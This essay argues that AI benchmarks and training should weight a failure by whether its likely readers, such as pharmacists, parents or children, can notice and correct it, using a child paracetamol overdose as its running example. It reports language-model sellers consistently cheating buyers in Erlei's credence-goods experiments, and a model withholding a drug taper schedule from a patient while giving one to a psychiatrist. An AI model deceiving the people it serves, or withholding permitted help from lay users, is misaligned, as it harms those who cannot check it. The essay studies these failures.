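# Weighting AI failures by whether the affected audience can notice them

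## What it means to weight a failure by who can notice it

Language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT, answer questions from specialists, adults with no training in the subject, and children. Researchers test these models on large sets of questions and count the wrong answers, and companies use the counts to decide what to train and release. The usual counts don't reflect who would have read a wrong answer. Weighting a failure by who can notice it means that the same mistake counts more heavily against a model when the people likely to receive it are unlikely to catch it.

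### One dose, three readers

Suppose someone asks an assistant how much infant paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) to give a feverish two-year-old who weighs 12 kg, and the assistant answers two teaspoonfuls of the concentrated drops. At 80 mg in every 0.8 ml, that is 1000 mg, or 83 mg per kilogram. This is six to eight times too much, and an overdose of paracetamol can damage the liver and kill. The figures come from *Can medical students identify a potentially serious acetaminophen dosing error* (Dudas and Barone, 2015), in which an actor playing a parent reported this dose to medical students. An AI could plausibly make a similar mistake. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, four assistants from 2025 checked 60 children's prescriptions for errors. Their accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%, and all four were right in both test languages on only 23 of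 the prescriptions.

Three people read the answer. A paediatric pharmacist routinely works out doses by weight and will probably question 83 mg per kilogram. A parent can check the label on the bottle, but the print is small and the child is crying. A ten-year-old looking after a little brother may not know that a dose depends on weight.

The answer is a *failure* for all of them, meaning that it is wrong, misleading or missing something needed. This depends on the truth and not on what the reader believes, so the dose is a failure whether the pharmacist laughs at it or the parent finds it reasonable. An answer that gave the right amount but left out how long to wait before the next dose would also be a failure. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice on 100 cases of the sort that general physicians send to specialists, and found that omissions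 made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

*Severity* is the harm that follows if somebody acts on the failure and nobody corrects it. Here it is the same for all three readers, because the dose could damage the toddler's liver whoever gives it. Actual outcomes can be a poor guide to severity, because treatment can prevent harm that the error would otherwise cause. *Be Careful, Mom and Doc* (Hon and Leung, 2009) describes a mother who missed the decimal point on a label and three times gave her five-month-old 15 ml of paracetamol instead of 1.5 ml. The child began vomiting, and blood tests in hospital showed raised liver enzymes, but the child recovered after a full course of an antidote.

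The *audience* is the people likely to receive and act on an output, described by what they know and what they can check. It doesn't always include the person who gets hurt. Infants and young children, as *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* points out, cannot recognise, question or refuse a wrong recommendation, so someone older has to catch the error.

The *notice rate* is the share of a given kind of failure that a given audience recognizes as wrong before acting on it. The medical students give a rough idea of this rate for people partway to expertise. Of 340 students, only 37 (11%) told the parent that the dose was too high. But just 161 had found out how much the child was getting, and the 37 were 23% of that group. The 23% figure is the closer parallel because someone reading an AI's answer already has the number in front of them.

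Figures for the other readers are harder to interpret. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* reports that pharmacists at one centre in Saudi Arabia intercepted most of the recorded errors before the medicine was dispensed. But the study counted only errors that pharmacists had detected, so the true notice rate is lower by an unknown amount. For parents, *Accuracy of Caregiver Dosing of Acetaminophen and Ibuprofen for Febrile Children* cites one study in which 43% of caregivers gave an accurate dose of fever medicine and another in which 10% did. A parent who cannot give the right dose has little to check an answer against, although giving a dose and doubting one are different tasks.

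Noticing a failure is only useful if there is still time to correct it. The *recovery rate* is the share of noticed failures that people correct soon enough to prevent the harm. Najafi Ghezeljeh, Ashghali Farahani and Kafami Ladani (2023), in *Attempting to protect self and patient*, interviewed 20 intensive care nurses in Tehran about the time between an error and the harm it causes. They describe recovery as identifying, interrupting and correcting the error. One nurse explained that when staff cannot correct an error, they watch the patient for the consequences, so the error is noticed but not recovered.

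*Residual harm* is the expected harm that remains after scaling down a failure's severity by the chance that its audience catches and fixes it in time. It is close to zero for the pharmacist reading the wrong dose, but may be close to the full severity for the ten-year-old. An *audience-aware weight* is a multiplier on a failure's penalty that rises as the audience becomes less likely to catch the failure.

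### Noticing, knowing, checking and being harmed

People can notice that something is wrong without knowing what is right. A parent may think two teaspoonfuls looks like a lot for a toddler, and that doubt is enough to make them check the label or call someone. Conversely, a pharmacist who knows the correct range may still approve a wrong dose at the end of a long shift.

Being able to check for an error is also different from noticing it. In Dudas and Barone's simulation, once a student asked about medicines, the actor took the bottle out of her purse and left it on the counter with its dosing instructions. Most students still let the error stand. Training made no detectable difference. Of the students who had taken a course on children's medication errors, 10% wrote the overdose in their notes, compared with 14% of those who had not. Dudas and Barone allow that some students may have noticed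 the error and thought it unimportant, so silence is imperfect evidence that they missed it. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay on everyday use of AI, Stein distinguishes users who do not know what a good output looks like from users who do not realise that anything has gone wrong. Nothing prompts the second group to check, however easy checking would be.

Experts can also notice too late. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* traced 60 errors with cancer drugs, 25 of which began when a doctor prescribed or transcribed the order. In all 25, the drug reached the patient. An adverse reaction revealed the mistake, or a professional or the patient discovered it afterwards, sometimes early enough to correct the remaining treatment. Doctors, pharmacists and nurses were all involved in the process, so it did not lack expertise. These failures still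 count as unnoticed under the definition above, because people noticed them only after acting on the order.

The same mistake can harm one person more than another, even if that person is better at spotting mistakes. A rich man with no grasp of finance might follow an assistant's bad tip and lose a sum he will never miss. A bookkeeper deep in debt would spot most such tips at once, but missing one would cost the rent. *Vulnerability* covers anything about a person that raises the harm from bad advice, including being unable to notice errors. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) counts low income, debt, isolation and chronic illness alongside low technical literacy. Weighting failures by the chance of noticing them would give more weight to the rich man's case than to the bookkeeper's, whereas weighting by money troubles would do the opposite.

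A reader's notice rate is not fixed. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, and both experts and novices show it. Stein mentions physicians who had the right diagnosis and changed it to a wrong one after consulting decision-support software. *Overreliance* is acting on a wrong AI output when it would have been better to check or ignore it. The notice rate also depends on the output's *legibility*, which is how easily a less capable checker can tell whether it is correct. A bare "two teaspoonfuls" is less legible than the same dose written in milligrams per kilogram beside the recommended range.

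### How models get their scores and their habits

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. Most commonly, a correct answer gets one point and anything else gets none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark this way, giving no credit for *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". On such a test, the overdose, a wrong date for a battle and an honest "I don't know" all score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

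Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in the question itself. A model told to answer only if it is more than 90% sure would gain 1 point for a correct answer, lose 9 for a wrong one and get 0 for abstaining. They remark that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they set that aside as impractical because it would depend on the problem, the application and the user group. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) returns to the point, observing that a made-up expansion of an acronym is less harmful than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

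A severity scale includes that difference in the score. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scores each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication) and fits a curve to how quickly a model's errors become rarer as severity increases. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate of 58.6%. On the fitted curves, errors become roughly 4.5 times rarer with each added point of severity for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B, so a much larger share of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors are serious. The measure is sensitive to how finely the scale is divided, and merging its nine steps into seven or five badly reshuffled the ranking of models.

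Medical benchmarks go further and multiply scores by a weight. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) multiplies the score for harmful omissions by the urgency of the case, from 1.0 for cases where caution is the right answer to 4.0 for emergencies. Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose those numbers because the ranking of models stayed stable around them, and nobody has shown that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Both benchmarks score the harm that could follow if someone takes the advice as it stands. On either scale, the overdose would count for far more than a wrong date, but it would get the same weight whether the pharmacist or the ten-year-old read it.

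Marking thousands of free-text answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a second large language model (LLM) that reads each answer along with a marking guide and assigns the grade. Judges can do this well. The one Wu and colleagues built agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another (0.80 and 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In Wang's audit, however, a third of the answers that judges placed at the middle of the severity scale deserved a milder grade.

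A judge also misses what its marking guide leaves out. Gringras compared one judge with a more structured review, which a language model ran using a physician's protocol. In 87% of the cases where the review found a harmful omission, the judge had recorded none. Two physicians graded a sample using the judge's guide and agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, or better, so Gringras blames the guide. Likewise, if a guide has no criteria about the reader, the grades won't account for the reader, whether a person or a program applies the guide.

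Scores influence models indirectly, through developers' choices, while training changes them directly. In *RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second program typically learns to predict their ratings, and training then shifts the model towards outputs that would rate highly. Behaviour that lowers the rating becomes rarer, but faults that don't affect it can become more common. Gringras suspects that this caused a pattern in Anthropic's model Claude Opus. When a patient with ten days of alprazolam left asked how to taper off the drug safely, the model withheld a schedule in all five graded responses. When a psychiatrist consulted it about the matching case, it supplied one in all five. If training penalises dangerous statements heavily and omissions hardly at all, the model is less likely to be penalised for refusing the patient. Gringras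 inferred this explanation from the behaviour of finished models, and the two requests also differed in wording and clinical detail.

### Three forms of the proposal

The weak form of the proposal involves only separate reporting. A developer who tests a model on questions about medicines would publish how often pharmacists, parents and children each notice the model's failures, without changing the overall score. If the model recommended an overdose, the results might show that most pharmacists caught the error and few ten-year-olds did.

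The middle form includes the audience in the score by multiplying each failure's severity-based penalty by the audience-aware weight, then adding up the results. This can reverse a ranking. For example, one model might make ten dosing errors so obvious that nearly every parent would balk at them, while another makes six that are equally dangerous but plausible enough that hardly any parent would. The model with six errors does better on a plain count, but the model with ten may do better when the errors are weighted for parents.

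Under the strong form, developers train on the weighted penalty. The overdose would then lower a model's reward more when the likely reader is a parent than when it is a pharmacist, and after many such corrections the model would treat the two differently. With a parent, it might abstain more readily, or show how to get from the child's weight to the number of spoonfuls so that the parent could follow the arithmetic.

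## The case for and against weighting, premise by premise

### Working out the weight

How much harm a kind of failure does depends on how often the model produces it, how likely people are to act on it, how many of them catch it in time, and how bad the results are for the rest. Multiplying these together gives an estimate:

*Expected harm = frequency × chance the user acts on the output × (1 − notice rate × recovery rate) × severity*

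The chance that the user acts has to mean the chance that they would use the answer if nothing seemed wrong with it. A parent who spots the overdose and ignores the answer is already counted in the notice rate, so counting them again as someone who didn't act would count the same catch twice. The notice rate times the recovery rate is the share of failures that a reader both spots and corrects in time, and 1 minus that product is the share not corrected in time.

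Suppose a pharmacist and a parent are equally likely to get the wrong paracetamol dose, and both would act on it if it looked fine to them. The rates below and the severity of 100 are made up.

| Reader | Notices | Recovers | Catches in time | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 90% | 95% | 85.5% | 14.5 |
| Parent | 15% | 90% | 13.5% | 86.5 |

The parent is left with about six times as much harm as the pharmacist. Dividing each harm by the severity gives weights of 0.145 for the pharmacist and 0.865 for the parent. Only the ratio matters for ranking models, so a tester could just as well count each error once for pharmacists and six times for parents.

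The ratio depends heavily on how good the expert is. A pharmacist who noticed 98% of these errors would leave 6.9, and the ratio would double to about 12.5. If the parent noticed twice as many, the ratio would fall only to 5. So anyone setting a weight needs a good estimate of what experts catch, and guessing this from their training is risky. In Dudas and Barone's simulation, 23% of the medical students who knew the dose objected to it. With the parent's recovery rate, an audience that noticed errors this often would leave 79.3, which is far closer to the parent's figure than to the pharmacist's.

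### Five premises

The formula gives the size of a weight, but it doesn't show that anyone should use one. The argument for using one has five premises:

1. Failures do harm when people act on them.
2. Noticing a failure averts harm.
3. Audiences differ in how often they notice.
4. Testers and developers can know the audience well enough.
5. Weighting changes models for the better.

Premise 1 is mostly conceptual because it follows almost directly from the definition of severity. Premise 2 is partly conceptual, since correcting an error in time prevents the harm, but how often noticing an error leads to correction is empirical. The other three premises are empirical.

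### From the error to the harm

One objection to premise 1 is that an error still does some harm when the reader catches it. The pharmacist has to look up the right dose, and after catching three bad answers may ignore a fourth that is correct. Suppose each noticed error adds 2 points for lost time and trust. The pharmacist's total rises from 14.5 to 16.3 and the parent's from 86.5 to 86.8, so the parent's is still more than five times as large. But for a trivial error with a severity of 1, the pharmacist's total would be larger, at about 1.9 compared with about 1.2 for the parent. The objection does little to weaken the case for weighting dangerous errors, but it is a good reason not to apply the same weight to typos and clumsy phrasing.

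Premise 2 fails when people notice an error but can't do anything about it. A parent might doubt a dose at night, find that the label has worn off and nobody is answering the phone, and give it anyway. If the pharmacist and the parent could each correct only 30% of the errors they noticed, the pharmacist would leave 73 uncorrected and the parent 95.5. That ratio of 1.3 would remove most of the reason for weighting. A weight based on notice rates alone would not account for whether people can correct what they notice.

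A more technical objection is that severity ratings may already reflect how hard an error is to detect, in which case the weight would count that difficulty twice. This could easily happen on Wang's scale, where the worst score is for confident fabrication, since confidence can stop a reader from doubting an answer. A rater scoring the overdose might also picture a worried parent and rate it as more severe for that reason. If the ratings already contained the whole sixfold difference, applying the weight would square it, and the parent's error would count about 36 times as much as the pharmacist's.

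The remedy is to ask raters how bad the outcome would be if someone followed the answer and nobody stepped in. Engineers already score severity and detectability on separate scales in failure mode and effects analysis. Old ratings are harder to repair because there may be no record of which reader the rater had in mind.

### Who reads it and who gets hurt

Premise 3 seems obviously true of the overdose, and experiments can measure the gap. But experts and novices ask different questions. A pharmacist has little reason to ask an assistant about ordinary paracetamol doses, but may ask about a rare drug interaction that most pharmacists would also need to look up. If the pharmacist noticed only 40% of errors on such questions, 62 points of harm would remain instead of 14.5. The weight should therefore depend on how often experts catch errors in answers to their own questions. They may catch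 these much less often than they would catch errors in answers to a novice's questions.

Notice rates also change as models improve. Stein points out that people scrutinise a system less when it has usually been right. If a model gives ten wrong doses per thousand answers and users catch six, four get through. If its developer then halves the error rate, but users relax and catch only one of the five remaining errors, four still get through. These numbers are also invented, and Stein doesn't measure the effect, but the example shows why a developer can't estimate the notice rate once and keep using it.

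Perhaps the most serious objection to a simple weight is that an error an expert misses may reach many people. If a pharmacist misses the wrong dose and passes it on to ten patients, the total is 10 × 14.5 = 145, compared with 86.5 for the parent. The pharmacist's error is worse than the parent's once it reaches six patients. An evaluator who gave less weight to errors made in front of experts would then be discounting the most harmful errors.

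The best reply is that the formula should also multiply by the number of people affected. The patients may also catch some of the errors. If each of the ten were a parent with the rates in the table, and caught errors independently of the pharmacist, the total would fall from 145 to about 125, still well above 86.5. But experts don't always reach more people, since a parent might post the answer to a group chat while the pharmacist advises one person. So an evaluator has to consider how many people will depend on the reader as well as how much the reader knows.

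Premise 4 is easier to meet when scoring a benchmark than when adjusting a model's answers to each reader. A tester scoring a benchmark needs only the mix of readers and doesn't have to identify anyone. If a fifth of the people asking about children's doses were pharmacists and the rest were parents, the average residual harm would be 72.1. Adjusting answers requires judging who is asking in each conversation, and a wrong guess could give novices worse service.

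### One standard for everyone

Premise 5 matters only when developers must choose which errors to fix, because a change that removes every error helps every audience. Suppose a team has time to fix only one of two faults, one that produces five wrong doses for pharmacists and another that produces a single wrong dose for a parent. The team should fix the pharmacists' fault if it counts errors, but the parent's if it compares residual harm, because the parent's one error comes to 86.5 and the pharmacists' five, at 14.5 each, come to 72.5.

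The case for uniform scoring is that it is simple and produces comparable scores. Two laboratories that mark the same answers against the same key should get the same count. If they weight by audience, they also have to agree on notice rates, recovery rates and the mix of users, and their scores can differ because they guessed differently. This is partly why Kalai and colleagues set harm-based penalties aside.

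Weights are also easy to abuse. A developer whose users are all parents could claim that half of them are pharmacists, and the average penalty would fall by 42%, from 86.5 to 50.5, without any change to the model. The same claim would not change a plain count of errors.

But uniform scoring isn't neutral about harm, because using a plain count to measure danger assumes that the pharmacist and the parent miss the same share of errors. For the overdose, that is probably wrong. The count works much better as a measure of correctness, which is the same for everyone. It therefore makes sense to keep publishing the count and to report the weighted figure beside it, along with the rates behind the weight, so that others can recalculate the figure using their own rates.

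### Duties to people who depend on us

So far the argument has treated the parent's 86.5 as a quantity to reduce, no matter who reduces it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin offers a reason why the developer might be responsible for reducing it. In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985), he argues that we owe more to our families, friends and clients than to strangers because of their vulnerability to us, and not, as traditionally thought, because we took on these duties voluntarily. If so, we can also have duties to people we have never promised anything, and his book *Protecting the Vulnerable* extends the principle to strangers, other countries and future generations.

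Vulnerability in this sense is a relation between people. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay that develops Goodin's account, quotes his book as saying that we are vulnerable to particular agents and particular threats. The duty falls on a particular agent because of that agent's "special ability to help". Vulnerability also comes in degrees. Lotz (2017), drawing on Goodin, writes that I am more vulnerable to you the more control you have over what happens to me and the more I stand to lose. A weight that varies by degree fits this account better than a fixed list of protected groups.

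The essay's version of the trolley problem resembles the choice between the two faults. Five people are standing on one track and can step off it, while a sixth lies unconscious on the other. According to the essay, few people would send the trolley towards the unconscious person. The pharmacists are like the five because they can usually avoid harm.

In that example, counting expected harm leads to the same choice, so Goodin's principle mainly adds an account of who owes the protection. *Professional Responsibilities*, another essay in the same series, argues that professionals owe special care to clients who depend on their skill and cannot secure the same benefit alone, whether or not anyone has agreed to this. A parent who asks an assistant about a dose depends on it in much the same way, and the developer is the one who can change how it answers.

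A developer might reply that looking after children is the parents' job. *Parental Responsibility* quotes a passage from Goodin that leaves room for this reply. In it, the duty arises from the child's vulnerability, but society decides who carries it, typically the biological parents. The reply is reasonable when a ten-year-old asks the question and a parent is in the next room, but less so when the parent is the one who can't tell that the dose is wrong.

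Others reject the principle itself. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* describes a rival view that special duties work like promises and contracts. On that view, a company that never agreed to protect parents from bad doses would owe them no special care. In *Defending the Welfare State* (Obler and Goodin, 1986), Jeffrey Obler disputes the claim that duties to needy strangers have the same source as duties to family, and Goodin defends it. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the expected-harm argument doesn't depend on the principle.

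The best reply is that Goodin's principle supports something broader than a weight for noticing. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, observe that everyone is vulnerable in one sense, but that people differ in their exposure to risk and in the resources they have to counter it. Those resources include savings as well as the ability to spot an error, so the indebted bookkeeper has a strong claim under Goodin's principle. Developers who base their weighting on the principle should also count losses like the bookkeeper's, most naturally as part of the severity of the harm to that person.

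### Goods that buyers cannot judge

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) sorts goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Buyers already know what petrol is like, can inspect clothes in the shop, and find out about wine by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced *credence goods*, such as car repairs and medical treatment, where buyers may not know even afterwards whether they got what they needed.

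Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain why a buyer doesn't notice an unnecessary repair. A car has either a minor or a major fault, and the garage does either a cheap or an expensive repair. The car works afterwards in three of the four combinations, so the owner learns that something went wrong only if the fault was major and the repair was cheap. An owner who paid for a new engine when the old one needed oil has a working car and doesn't find out that the replacement was unnecessary.

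Commercial pressure provides another argument for weighting, which the residual-harm formula doesn't contain. Customers who notice errors can complain or go elsewhere, so developers already have a commercial reason to fix errors that annoy pharmacists. Parents who never discover an error put no such pressure on the developer, and the error may last much longer. Giving more weight to errors that the audience is unlikely to notice would partly make up for the missing complaints.

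Some evidence suggests that informed customers get better service. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) describes a field experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took significantly longer detours when passengers seemed not to know the way. The Athens result is more convincing, because doctors' families may differ from other families in health or how they feel about surgery.

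Markets can sometimes solve the problem on their own. Suppose a cheap repair costs a garage 2 and an expensive one costs it 6. If it charges 4 and 8, it earns 2 either way and has no reason to lie. If it charges 4 and 10, it earns more from the expensive repair and will recommend that to everyone. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, customers work this out from the price list, so garages do best by setting equal margins and being honest. This requires customers to be alike and to stay with the garage that made the diagnosis. They must also either be able to see which repair they got (*verifiability*) or be protected by a rule against doing too little (*liability*). Chiu and Karni model a market in which customers differ and can seek a second opinion, and find that some fraud always remains.

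Dulleck and colleagues tested this with 936 people playing buyers and sellers. Theory predicted that either verifiability (buyers can see what they received) or liability (sellers are held responsible for it) would be enough, but liability made a large difference and verifiability made little or none. Letting sellers build a reputation hardly helped, and competition lowered prices but didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable. For AI, this favours penalising the developer's model over warning users to check its answers.

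Liability stopped sellers from doing too little, but not from doing or charging too much. A model penalised heavily for dangerous advice could respond similarly, by telling every parent with a feverish toddler to go to hospital. The weight would have to apply to needless alarm as well, since parents may be just as bad at spotting that.

The best objection to the whole comparison is that these models are about cheating. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explicitly leave out differences in how well experts diagnose and treat, and an assistant that gets a dose wrong is usually making an honest mistake. Chiu and Karni add that the problem depends on the same seller providing both the diagnosis and the treatment. The assistant doesn't sell paracetamol, so it gains nothing from recommending too much of it.

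That reply is weaker when a language model has something to sell. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used language models as sellers in similar markets. Buyers had an even chance of a large or a small problem, and earned 10 if the seller solved it or 1.6 if they walked away. The models consistently tried to cheat. When models were also the buyers and sellers had no liability, no interaction succeeded, partly because the buyers didn't trust the sellers. Markets with human buyers and AI sellers were generally less efficient than all-human ones, and their sellers earned more.

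The models cheated less when Erlei gave them an objective that took other people's earnings into account. In another version, human sellers could let a model make their decisions and choose its objective. When buyers could see that objective, sellers who had picked one that took others' earnings into account won most of the business and efficiency rose sharply, but the gain disappeared when the objective was hidden. These results give premise 5 some support, because they show that a model's objective can affect how it treats buyers who can't check its work. But the models in these markets had information about which treatment the buyer needed and chose whether to provide it. A model that gives a parent the wrong dose may not have the right one, and a new objective can't supply that information, although it might make the model more likely to express uncertainty.

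## What adults without expertise notice

### Planted errors in a statistics course

In an experiment, adults learning statistics from a chatbot reported about 15% of its errors. Li, Song and colleagues built the chatbot to teach introductory statistics online and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying (*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, 2025). The details come from *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), a release from Li's university. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They worked through practice problems, asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it, and could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine. Every answer had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage people to use it.

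On average, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error the chatbot made. Those who met errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Undetected errors also lowered learners' belief in their own ability. That makes sense, because someone who trusts a wrong explanation and then fails the problem will probably blame themselves.

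The design was quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers did not form the groups entirely at random, so some of the gap in scores could come from differences between the groups. But those differences would have to be large to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

The 15% is a reporting rate, and some learners, like some of Dudas and Barone's medical students, may have noticed an error without reporting it. The scores give a rough idea of how many noticed. Suppose learners who noticed an error scored about 63%, the same as the group that never saw one, and learners who missed it got everything wrong. An average score of 27.5% would then mean that about 44% noticed. If learners who missed the error still got a fifth of the problems right, the share falls to about 17%. The true share could be higher than either figure if many people realised that the chatbot was wrong but couldn't work out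 the right answer. Even so, the scores make it unlikely that most learners noticed the errors and corrected them without reporting them.

People with less experience of chatbots and those whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report errors, but scores fell more among women and people who knew less statistics beforehand. One possible explanation is that some learners ignored the chatbot without reporting it and so avoided being misled, while others reported as often as anyone but had no other knowledge to rely on when they missed an error. A tester who set weights from reports alone would give extra weight to errors shown to non-native English speakers but not to errors shown to women, whose scores fell more.

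### Wrong feedback that people could see through

A mathematics trial had a more encouraging result. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, who worked on twelve problems. One group got correct feedback from a language model, one got feedback that was wrong half the time, one got feedback that was always wrong, and one got none. All learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson.

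Learners given correct feedback and learners given only wrong feedback both improved more than learners given none. Those given only wrong feedback also spent longer on the problems and felt more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the mistakes and learned by puzzling over them. Consistent with this, learners who got more wrong feedback rated it less accurate. People who knew more mathematics at the start were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate.

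The subject matter may explain much of the difference from Li's experiment. A learner can redo a calculation and see that the feedback is wrong, but can't check a false statement about what a statistical term means this way. It is also easier to sense that a tutor is unreliable than to identify which of its statements are false, and a tutor that is wrong every time is easy to recognize as unreliable.

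The half-wrong feedback did not produce a significant gain over no feedback. The trial doesn't establish that mixed advice is worse than consistently bad advice, since one group's gain can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the two groups differ little. Mixed advice could be worse if the correct half leads people to trust the rest. Real assistants do give mixed advice, and people struggle with it.

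### Choosing among a chatbot's suggestions

The best evidence on mixed advice comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK scenarios that doctors had written, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

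When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without chatbots chose the right action about as often as the people using them, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

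Part of the trouble was that users left out information, as they did at the start of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66–73% of the time. In the rest, users faced an omission, which is especially hard to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

People also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants did only slightly better than chance.

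The comparison shows how little people filtered the suggestions when nobody had told them which were wrong, but it only approximates a notice rate. Participants could add conditions of their own, and a condition counted as correct only if it was on a list drawn up by four doctors, so a suggestion missing from the list wasn't necessarily unreasonable. Participants were also acting out somebody else's symptoms, and the three models date from 2024.

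Some users did steer the conversation away from a mistake, but novices are at a disadvantage because they see only one answer. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Anyone who saw both replies would have known that something was wrong.

Bean and colleagues also tried to predict these results without human participants. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them, and simulated users did better than real ones and varied less. So a tester who wants a notice rate for the public will probably have to measure it with members of the public.

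### Following a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with very little scrutiny. They tested for it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always confidently and with a short explanation.

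In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it wasn't. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the chatbot was wrong, they followed its answer about 80% of the time.

Across all three experiments, Shaw and Nave recorded what happened after a participant consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer:

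| Situation | Followed the wrong answer | Rejected it, answered correctly | Rejected it, still answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments together | 73.2% | 19.7% | 7.1% |
| Paid for accuracy, with feedback | 57.9% | 37.1% | about 5% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | about 80% | 6.2% | 13.8% |

These figures come close to separating noticing from recovery, which few experiments do. If rejecting the answer counts as noticing, people noticed about 27% of the wrong answers overall and corrected 74% of those. With payment and feedback, they noticed 42% and corrected 88% of those. Under time pressure, they noticed 20% and corrected 31% of those. The time-pressure figures are less reliable because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, and some people who ran out of time may not have noticed anything.

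The puzzles probably make people look more gullible than they are. Many participants would have thought of the chatbot's wrong answer by themselves, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some of those who "followed" the chatbot would therefore have given the same answer without it. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm it did.

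Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, looked at the earlier decision of whether to answer at all. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They chose details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

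When no money was at stake, people declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions without AI, depending on the experiment, and between 1% and 6% with AI. The largest drop was from 44% to 3%, but the rate fell in all five experiments. It made no difference whether people had to ask for the AI's answer or it appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results.

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, 9.2% compared with 27.5% without it. Some of them must have dropped answers that they knew or could have worked out. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

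In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They got more questions right than people who had the AI but no money at stake, and where they could choose whether to consult the AI, they did so a little less often. But they declined at most 8% of the questions, compared with 21–41% for people who had the same payments and no AI. A parent with a sick child has much more at stake than 10 cents, so these experiments may understate how often people would hesitate over a dose. But being careful is of limited use to a parent who doesn't know what a safe dose looks like.

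Since the researchers picked questions that the model would get wrong, the results don't show that AI makes people less accurate in general. Nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much. Still, in these experiments, a model that declined to answer would probably have left people better off than one that guessed, because many of them would have admitted that they didn't know. A parent who admits to not knowing the right dose may ring a pharmacist. A wrong answer can do harm by removing that doubt, and a benchmark that gives zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention ignores the difference.

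### Readers who cannot check

Translation is the clearest case of an audience that has nothing to check the output against. Suppose a French leaflet for parents gives six hours as the wait between doses, and the English translation gives four. The English sentence reads normally, so a parent who can't read French would notice the error only by already knowing the right interval or finding another source.

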